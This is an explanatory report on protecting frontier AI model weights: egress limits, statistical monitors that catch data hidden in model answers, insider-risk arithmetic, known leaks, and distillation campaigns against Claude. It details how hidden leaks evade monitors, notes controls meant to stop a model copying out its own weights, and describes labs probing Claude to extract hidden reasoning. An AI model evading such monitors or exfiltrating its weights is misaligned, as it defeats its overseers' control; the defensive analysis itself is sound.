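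They tested four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checks would limit hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, making the theft take at least 200 times as long. In their example, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but they must mean gigabytes, because 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes and the theft would then take eight days even without checks.

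The false-alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 per cent in their summary but as 0.01 per cent in their list of results. An honest answer of 300 tokens would contain three false flags on average at a rate of 1 per cent, while at 0.01 per cent only about one such answer in 33 would contain any.

The table applies the safeguards to the 10-terabyte file. It assumes that the company lowers its cap in line with any compression.

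| Outbound traffic before compression | Cap only | Cap, with answers compressed to a tenth | Cap, with checks that leave 0.5% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 1,000 days | 20,000 days |
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 100 days | 2,000 days |

On this route, a good safeguard outweighs a tenfold rise in use. If a company introduces checks and then serves ten times as many people, the thief needs 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, up from 100 days before the checks. The company would lose the whole benefit only if its traffic grew 200-fold.

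However, the effects of the two safeguards don't multiply. A token can carry about 16 bits, and 0.5 per cent of that is 0.08 bits. Compression reduces the space that legitimate text takes up, but it doesn't reduce the 0.08 bits per token that a thief can hide in the text before it is compressed. With both safeguards, the theft would still take about 20,000 days, rather than the 200,000 it would take if their effects multiplied. Compression is more useful as a backup, because the tighter cap still applies if the thief defeats the checks.

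Checking answers for hidden data takes relatively little computation. The server can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it token by token, and it needs to check only a sample. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. On a service ten times as large, a thief can send the same amount of data by altering only 0.1 per cent of answers. The company then needs about 4,600 checks for the same chance of catching one, so the number of checks has to grow in proportion to traffic.

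The 0.5 per cent figure may not hold at a frontier company, because the largest model tested is far smaller than a frontier model and commercial services are noisier than a laboratory. When Rinberg and colleagues repeated one question 1,000 times with the same seed on OpenAI's 4o-mini, the answers diverged at about 5 per cent of the points in the text, compared with 0.2 per cent on a Llama model they ran themselves. More of this ordinary variation makes a thief harder to detect, and some methods that companies use to speed up their models could increase it further.

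The scheme also requires that the thief be unable to tamper with the checking server or the records, predict which answers the server will check, or influence the seeds. These conditions are hard to meet against a state that has already taken over the main servers. The calculation leaves out side channels, such as messages encoded in the timing of answers. The researchers see the scheme as one of several defences that together could help a company move from SL3 to SL4.

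### Watching for a slow leak

A single suspicious token is weak evidence, so a patient thief can spread his data thinly over many answers. The company has to add up the evidence over time. If it checks the total after every answer, it will eventually raise a false alarm unless it corrects for the number of checks. The 2025 work left open how to do this.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) address this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* with a monitor that keeps a running score. They first use honest answers to measure how often mismatches occur and how close the competing tokens usually are when they do. The score starts at 1. Each answer with an unusual mismatch multiplies it by a number above 1, and every other answer multiplies it by a number below 1. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. Honest traffic gives the score no tendency to grow,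 so the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the company keeps watching.

The method considers how close the competing tokens were because mismatches alone are too common. Depending on the model, between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one. But honest mismatches cluster where two tokens were nearly tied, so a mismatch where one token was clearly ahead is more suspicious.

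The researchers tested this on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each test. Against a thief who didn't know the seeds, the monitor caught every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. They also tried the 2025 classification as an alarm that goes off at the first token it labels dangerous. It missed all of these thefts and went off on every honest stream. This is a harsh test of the earlier work, which never proposed this alarm rule, but it shows that labelling individual tokens isn't enough for a monitoring system.

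A thief who knows the seeds is harder to catch, because he can keep his changes to places where an honest mismatch would be likely. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every such thief who leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits, and on OLMoE it caught fewer than 2 per cent at 0.046 bits. The last two models produce more honest mismatches, including some where one token was well ahead of the others, so the leaks don't stand out.

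A large service answers 250 questions quickly, so a company could monitor far more answers than the researchers did. That would help only if the leak pushed the rate of unusual mismatches above the rate measured without a leak. The guarantee against false alarms also no longer holds if customers start asking different kinds of questions or the company changes its servers, and both will happen at a company that is expanding quickly. The company would have to measure the normal rate again each time.

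Even the leaks that go undetected are slow. At 0.046 bits per token and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, a thief would need more than nine years to send out 10 terabytes. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that the rates they failed to detect may be too slow for stealing weights but could still be used to steal something short. A ten-kilobyte description of a training method would fit into about 1.7 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a day's output.

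### Thefts that don't depend on traffic

Egress limits don't protect algorithmic secrets, which are small. They can also fail to protect the weights if the company keeps encrypted backups in a less secure place and doesn't guard the key. A thief who has copied a backup needs only the key to decrypt it, and a key is short enough to pass under any practical limit. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want companies to guard backups and keys as carefully as the servers that answer customers.

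A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. To guard against this, Greenblatt proposes a single entrance, searches on the way out, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another. He considers it a big win if thieves have to steal the weights in person, since a foreign intelligence service can't do that from its own offices. Insiders remain a danger because some may be allowed to move the weights by routes the limit doesn't cover.

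An intruder may also run the model on the company's own machines, without copying the weights out, until someone finds him. His prompts and the model's answers contain little data, so an egress limit hardly hinders him.

### Which companies use egress limits

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress controls in May 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other new protections. It expected to lower the limits on outgoing data over time until even a thief who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. Setting up the controls also forced staff to find out where the company's data was going. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and it saw egress limits as a step towards that.

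In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on the same controls to make it harder for its model Claude Opus 4.6 to copy out its own weights. It expected employees who monitor computing jobs to notice one that used an unusual amount of bandwidth. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote the papers on text compression, checking answers and continuous detection.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a different kind of control. The company's research systems block all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. This restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. It stops a thief from sending the weights straight to his own server, but it doesn't slow him down if he can use an approved connection.

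## How more copies and more people with access raise the risk

Egress limits slow a thief who works over the network, but they do little against someone who can physically reach the machines or has permission to move the weights. Wide deployment tends to increase the number of such people because it adds sites that hold the weights and organisations that run those sites.

### Sites, organisations and people

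If a company opens a new site with the same software and rules as its other sites, it may add little risk beyond having another building to guard, because a flaw in the shared software would already expose the other sites. A new organisation brings its own software, managers, suppliers and hiring, and a thief can pick whichever organisation is weakest. Suppose two cloud providers each add 0.01 a month to the hazard, and the leader then brings in a less careful one that adds 0.03. If all three host the same number of copies, the new provider holds a third of the copies but accounts for three-fifths of the hazard from hosting.

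Amazon, Google and, most recently, Microsoft were hosting Anthropic's Claude models by November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka inferred that Amazon and Google each kept the weights in many data centres, based on the regions where customers could use Claude. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied to the post but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships, so the number of sites remains an outsider's inference.

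Some developers also let customers run the model themselves. According to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, the French company Mistral builds its models so that businesses can host them on a modest cluster on their own premises. Each customer that does this has a copy of the weights at a site, and among staff, that the developer doesn't manage.

Concentrating AI work in one place should make it easier to protect. In Dean's scenario, China gathers its national AI effort in a single development zone while American data centres stay scattered. Partly for this reason, he expects China to finish securing its weights a few months before the United States.

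### The chance that somebody is compromised

The earlier formula for how long a group can keep a secret also gives the chance that at least one of n people is compromised. If each person independently has a probability p of being compromised, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5 per cent, it is 99 per cent for 1,000 people, 63 per cent for 200 and 39 per cent for 100.

The inputs come from Dean, who assumed that in late 2024 around 1,000 employees of a leading American AI company could work with its weights in their daily research. He also assumed that about 0.5 per cent of employees with privileged access were leaking sensitive information to the other side, either as spies or under coercion. He chose that rate to roughly match the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project.

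A historical count of spies omits those who were never caught, and a wartime physicist may have had different reasons to spy from those of an AI engineer today. The chance of at least one compromised person depends heavily on the rate, p. If p is 0.05 per cent, that chance is 39 per cent for 1,000 people and 5 per cent for 100. If p is 1 per cent, the peak that Dean expected in 2026, the chance is 63 per cent even for 100 people.

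Dean also used a poll of ten participants in a security forecasting session. On average, they gave a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government picked the researchers to avoid this. Under the formula, that works out to about 0.36 per cent per person. For a Chinese project they gave 32 per cent, or about 0.19 per cent per person. These are the guesses of ten people, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the Manhattan Project figure.

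The groups of 200 and 100 people come from the part of the forecast about algorithmic secrets. They are employees of the leading American company with privileged access, meaning authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of recent information. Their number is forecast to rise from 1,000 in December 2024 to 2,000 in December 2026, when 20 of them are compromised. It then falls to 300 by April 2027, 200 by August and 100 by December, as AI takes over research and the company isolates its remaining staff from one another's work.

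Dean did not forecast how many people would be able to reach the weights. That group probably overlaps with the people who know the training methods, but an engineer can know a method without having access to the weights, and a technician may have access without knowing any of the methods. His headcounts also leave out cloud providers' staff.

### From a compromised insider to a theft

A compromised employee still has to get the weights past egress limits, access logs and colleagues, so the 99 per cent is an upper bound on the chance that a disloyal insider steals them. The overall chance of theft could be higher, because a hacker can also take over an honest employee's account. One commenter on Habryka's post pointed out that criminal groups typically work this way.

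Suppose each compromised person has a 2 per cent chance a month of getting the weights out. Five such people together create a hazard of about 0.10 a month, the rate used in the simple model. The table shows the resulting chance of theft within a year, with p at 0.5 per cent. It also shows the chance that at least two people are compromised, which matters if a company requires a second person to approve any access to the weights, as Anthropic does.

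| People with access | Expected number compromised | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two | Chance of theft within a year, with no second approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 96% | 66% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 26% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |

Cutting the access list from 1,000 people to 200 would probably leave the company with one compromised insider instead of five. That lowers the chance of having any compromised insiders by only about a third, but it lowers the chance of theft by more than two-thirds.

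Requiring a second person's approval also works much better when fewer people have access. Among 1,000 people, a spy can almost certainly find a compromised colleague to approve his request. Among 100, there is only a 9 per cent chance that at least two people are compromised, and they might be working for different countries. A company with a long access list can still make the rule effective by choosing the approver at random. If five people in 1,000 are compromised, a request from one of them would go to another about once in 250 times.

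These figures all assume that each person is compromised independently, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the 1,000 people work in 20 teams of 50, and a thief who takes over the computer of a team's administrator gets the whole team's accounts. If each team has a 0.5 per cent chance of this, each person still has the same 0.5 per cent chance as before. But the chance that anybody is compromised falls from 99 per cent to about 10 per cent, because there are only 20 independent chances of a compromise instead of 1,000. If one happens, the thief has 50 accounts and can approve his own requests. The formula therefore overstates how often a company is compromised and understates how bad each case is. A spy who helps his friends get hired has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

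The probability p may also change as n falls. A foreign intelligence service can concentrate on the few people who still have access, while the company can vet 100 people more carefully than 1,000. Dean assumed that the two effects would roughly cancel out. In his scenario, the last American spy loses access when the group shrinks from 200 to 100, but if p stayed at 0.5 per cent, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of at least one spy among the 100.

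### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, including corporate espionage teams. The policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders compromised by a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

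Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the data centres where Claude runs, and they also compete in AI. If a senior executive at one of them ordered its espionage team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to another machine. Protecting the machines against that much access is extremely hard. Anthropic had published a paper on the safeguards needed, and Habryka believed that most data centres didn't yet have most of them. He concluded that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers.

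He didn't think such a theft was likely. He guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of it, and a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. Even if every attempt succeeded, a 6 per cent annual chance would add only about 0.005 a month to a hazard of 0.10.

Clinton replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the May amendment put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve of such a theft at current levels of AI capability. He also cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support a broad reading of "insider".

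Habryka objected that hardly anybody else read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while other readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and he didn't think that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had it. He later added that he considered the policy to cover partner staff who had only physical access. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know all the details.

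Another commenter thought that someone standing next to a server could not get the weights out of it, and gave Amazon's Nitro System as an example of a system that prevents this. Amazon designed this combination of hardware and software so that none of its staff, however senior, can access a customer's data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

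Habryka's argument and the defence of the cloud providers were partly about different attackers. Nitro is a strong obstacle to a single technician, who has to act without his employer noticing. It is less reassuring against the company that builds and runs the system, which was the attacker in Habryka's scenario. A leader worried about a rival state has more reason to fear the technician than the company, so the defence of the cloud providers is stronger in that case than in Habryka's. But Anthropic's standard excludes insiders working for a state, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping them.

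If Dean's rate of 0.5 per cent applied to 2,000 or 3,000 cloud workers, 10 to 15 of them would be compromised. That is probably an overestimate, because he set the rate for the people a foreign intelligence service has most reason to recruit, and many of the cloud workers may never learn which machines hold the weights.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, and that the exchange had made him doubt whether the policy should be so detailed. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic moved its concrete security plans into "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", whose goals are "not hard commitments".

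### Letting researchers work without the weights

A company can also reduce the number of people with access to its weights by changing how its researchers work. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* guesses that 90 per cent of the researchers who fine-tune models (train finished models further) at frontier companies do so by running their own programs on machines that can read the weights. Such a program can save a copy of the weights, which the researcher can move elsewhere. Large files are common in this work, so the copy may not stand out, and the researcher could also split it into pieces.

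Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets researchers train a model without giving them its weights, which stay on a server. Using a few basic commands, researchers create a LoRA, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the model while its original weights stay fixed. They then send training examples and a formula for scoring the model's output. The server runs the model, calculates how the LoRA should change, and updates it when they ask. They can also request answers from the adjusted model and download the LoRA. Because they choose the scoring formula and the order of the steps, they can build most of the usual training methods. Earlier services mostly let customers supply data for a method the provider had already chosen.

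Thinking Machines built Tinker for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Redwood Research proposes that frontier companies build something similar for their own staff, and expects that most of their research could then continue without direct access to dangerous weights. People who make models run faster, or who study the early stages of training, can often use small models or early versions of large ones. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, are the main group who need the best model's weights.

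If 1,000 people now have access and only a tenth of them need it, limiting access to that tenth cuts the expected number of compromised insiders from 5 to 0.5. If access also requires a second person's approval, a theft would take two compromised people, and there is a 9 per cent chance that the company has them. The server becomes an obvious target, but Redwood Research considers it far easier to defend than the current arrangement. Training through it might also be slower, because instructions have to travel back and forth over the network. Redwood was not an entirely disinterested reviewer, since Thinking Machines had given it early access in exchange for bug reports and the use of Redwood's name in the announcement.

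The same interface can keep weights away from AI research agents, which matters more as companies give these agents more of their work. The formula is a poor guide to this risk because a thousand copies of one model are likely to have the same weaknesses. An attacker who finds a way to turn one agent against the company can probably turn the rest.

A leader can make this change without giving up any customers. In the simple model, it lowers a, the part of the hazard that doesn't depend on deployment, and so delays the theft. Safer hosting may not delay it.

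### Two leaks and an insider

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Researchers had to request access and agree to a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later, on 3 March, somebody on the forum 4chan posted a link to the files, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. Other users soon put copies on other sites, and Meta filed requests to take them down. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes a letter in which two US senators wrote that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal.

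Nobody had to break into Meta to get LLaMA's weights, because Meta had sent them to people outside the company. The week it took for them to leak is therefore a poor estimate of the time to theft at a company that keeps its weights on guarded servers. But the leak does show that a release limited to approved users can be riskier than a service open to the public, because Meta gave each approved user the file. A company that sells answers from its own servers can have hundreds of millions of users without giving the file to any of them.

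Mistral's leak came through a customer. On or about 28 January 2024, a user calling himself "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that came close to GPT-4 on one test. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The files held a compressed version of an old model that Mistral had, in his words, distributed "quite openly". The leak came about four months after Mistral finished the model's main training in late September 2023.

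Mistral had watermarked the leaked version, which can help a company trace a copy but doesn't stop anyone from using it. The leak also shows that the developer's own security gives little protection once a customer has the file. A frontier company that installed its best model on customers' premises would have to trust every customer's staff not to leak it, unless the hardware kept them from copying it.

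The best-documented insider case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, nearly two years after the copying began.

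In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

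On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He was also fined $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four others in October, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

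Ding took no weights, and his method would have worked much less well for them. Two thousand pages of text, at about 3 kilobytes each, come to 6 megabytes, less than a millionth of the size of a 10-terabyte model. Dean thought Google might guard its weights better than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but that secrets were poorly protected across the industry. He suggested that even an amateur might get important secrets, for example by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

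The case is more worrying as evidence about people. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. Yet Ding kept copying for about a year, and he still worked at Google when he took the documents home. A trained, government-backed spy would probably be harder to catch, and the sentence may not deter him much, particularly if he can leave the country before anyone notices the theft.

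## How public access lets rivals copy abilities without the weights

A company can lose its lead even if nobody steals its weights, because rivals can train their own models on the answers it sells. This practice, called distillation, shortens the company's lead and gives it less time to profit from its model, but doesn't change how soon the weights are stolen.

In the simple model, rivals' own progress adds a fixed amount to the rate at which the leader's advantage ends. With distillation, part of that amount depends on the leader's choices, because rivals can only train on answers they can get from the leader's model.

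### How one model learns from another

"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to the possible next tokens. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal the information this requires, so rivals train on the text the model produces instead. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains this in Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3.

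A distiller starts by collecting prompts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts the usual number at around a million and says that finding good ones is now often the hardest part. The distiller sends the prompts to the leader's model, saves the replies and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own model to predict each reply one token at a time, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

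A teacher model often writes out its reasoning at length before it answers a hard question. That reasoning is especially valuable because a student can learn the method from it as well as the answer. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. Developers therefore hide the raw reasoning from customers, and distillers look for ways to make the model reveal it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one Chinese lab tried more than 12,000 requests on Claude, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

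Reinforcement learning comes after fine-tuning. The student attempts tasks with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The student has to make these attempts itself, so the distiller can't replace them with the teacher's answers, though the teacher can still write tasks or grade attempts. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but Lambert thinks the samples were too few to have had much effect.

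### What a student picks up

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its paper *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, with smaller models trained on R1's output. Model sizes are given in active parameters, the ones a model uses for any one token.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Easier maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
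|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 per cent of its teacher's score on the easier maths but only 69 per cent on the science questions. The smallest student did little better than guessing on the science questions, which have four options each. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than their larger counterparts on tasks that depend on recalling many facts. Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, which makes them look better than they are.

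Distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it has little training data. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics test on which US companies are far ahead. A rival could have a frontier model answer a set of physics problems and use the answers as initial training data for its own model.

But the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. The teams at two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and Lambert says a smaller model often works better. A leader's newest model may therefore be less useful to a distiller than its test scores suggest.

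### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies reach it through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 such accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) traces some of the traffic to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matches the timing of MiniMax's traffic to the company's public product plans.

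Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A leader that releases a better model to the public can therefore expect rivals to start collecting the new model's answers almost at once.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers: 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September Anthropic had raised its count to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period and 1.6 million in the second, either because the campaign grew or because Anthropic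 later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

The September report covered seven Chinese labs, and Anthropic gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
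| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | n/a |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total | n/a |

These counts don't measure how much useful training data each company got. Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Moonshot may have sent some of the requests only to serve customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. But SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and Anthropic can't easily count those.

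US officials took up the accusations. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, while its technology adviser Michael Kratsios defended "legitimate" distillation as vital to open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they had copied. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe it has made their development much faster and cheaper.

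Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, and for part of that time US export controls kept everyone from using Fable 5. Lambert concludes from the timing that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions Opus, an older line of models, in its account of Moonshot's campaign, and the only attempt to distill Fable that the report describes is one that Zhipu gave up. The agencies may have evidence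 they haven't published, but for now the claim about Fable 5 is less well supported than the general claim that Moonshot distilled Claude.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that one reason for going public then was to build a case against selling more chips to Chinese companies. Anthropic supports chip export controls, and its post making the accusations argued that distillation makes them more necessary. That is a reason to be careful with its claims about how much distillation matters, but less reason to doubt the number of exchanges, which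 Anthropic can see in its own records.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The gap has ranged from four months to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*.

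Open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones from January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so these figures suggest that Chinese companies have narrowed the gap somewhat, though they don't show how.

Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index found that the best Chinese model scored only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one (The Next Web, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). But a small difference in scores can take months to close. Lambert adds that Chinese companies approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models seem closer to the frontier than they are.

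Kimi K3 did very well on some tests and badly on others. It beat Fable 5 in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after K3's release, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far it got towards a working attack. It scored 32 per cent and never gained full control of the target, the most serious stage, which the best US models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, it got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

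The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of good code but few examples of attacks. The institutes tested the US models with those safeguards off, so they measured skills that a rival could hardly copy through distillation.

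If this is right, a leader can sell a model widely and still keep its lead in the fields it blocks. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking, and the test doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even if the exchanges used for training contain little about those subjects. Blocking a field would then slow rivals down but wouldn't stop them from gaining skills in it.

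### How many months of that come from distillation

All of these gaps come from a period when Chinese companies were distilling American models. To find the effect of distillation, one would need to know how large the gap would have been without it, which nobody can observe.

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing distillation saves. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 needed several times less computing to reach a given score on science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on maths. Epoch AI thinks such narrow tests exaggerate the benefit. Olmo 3, which used distillation among other methods, beat comparable open models across many tests with a sixth of the training data, and Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. It tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the computing a company needs by several times, but probably not by enough to close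 the tenfold gap between some Chinese companies and the leaders.

The computing that distillation saves a rival can be roughly converted into months. Suppose the rival's effective computing, which counts both new chips and better methods, grows by a factor of g each year. If distillation cuts the computing it needs by a factor of s, the rival gets the same abilities 12 × ln s/ln g months sooner. If g is 10, a threefold saving puts the rival 5.7 months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and a twofold saving 3.6 months. A rival now seven months behind the leader after a threefold saving would have been nearly 13 months behind without distillation.

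That calculation assumes the saving applies to everything the rival spends on computing. But MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, and distillation may do little to reduce the cost of experiments. If final training takes a third of the budget and distillation makes only that part three times cheaper, the total falls by 22 per cent. At the same growth rate, this would shorten the lead by 1.3 months, compared with nearly six if the saving applied to all the rival's computing.

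The two sides disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese companies' progress. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation must be central to the companies' work. Anthropic likewise says the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, calls distillation part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

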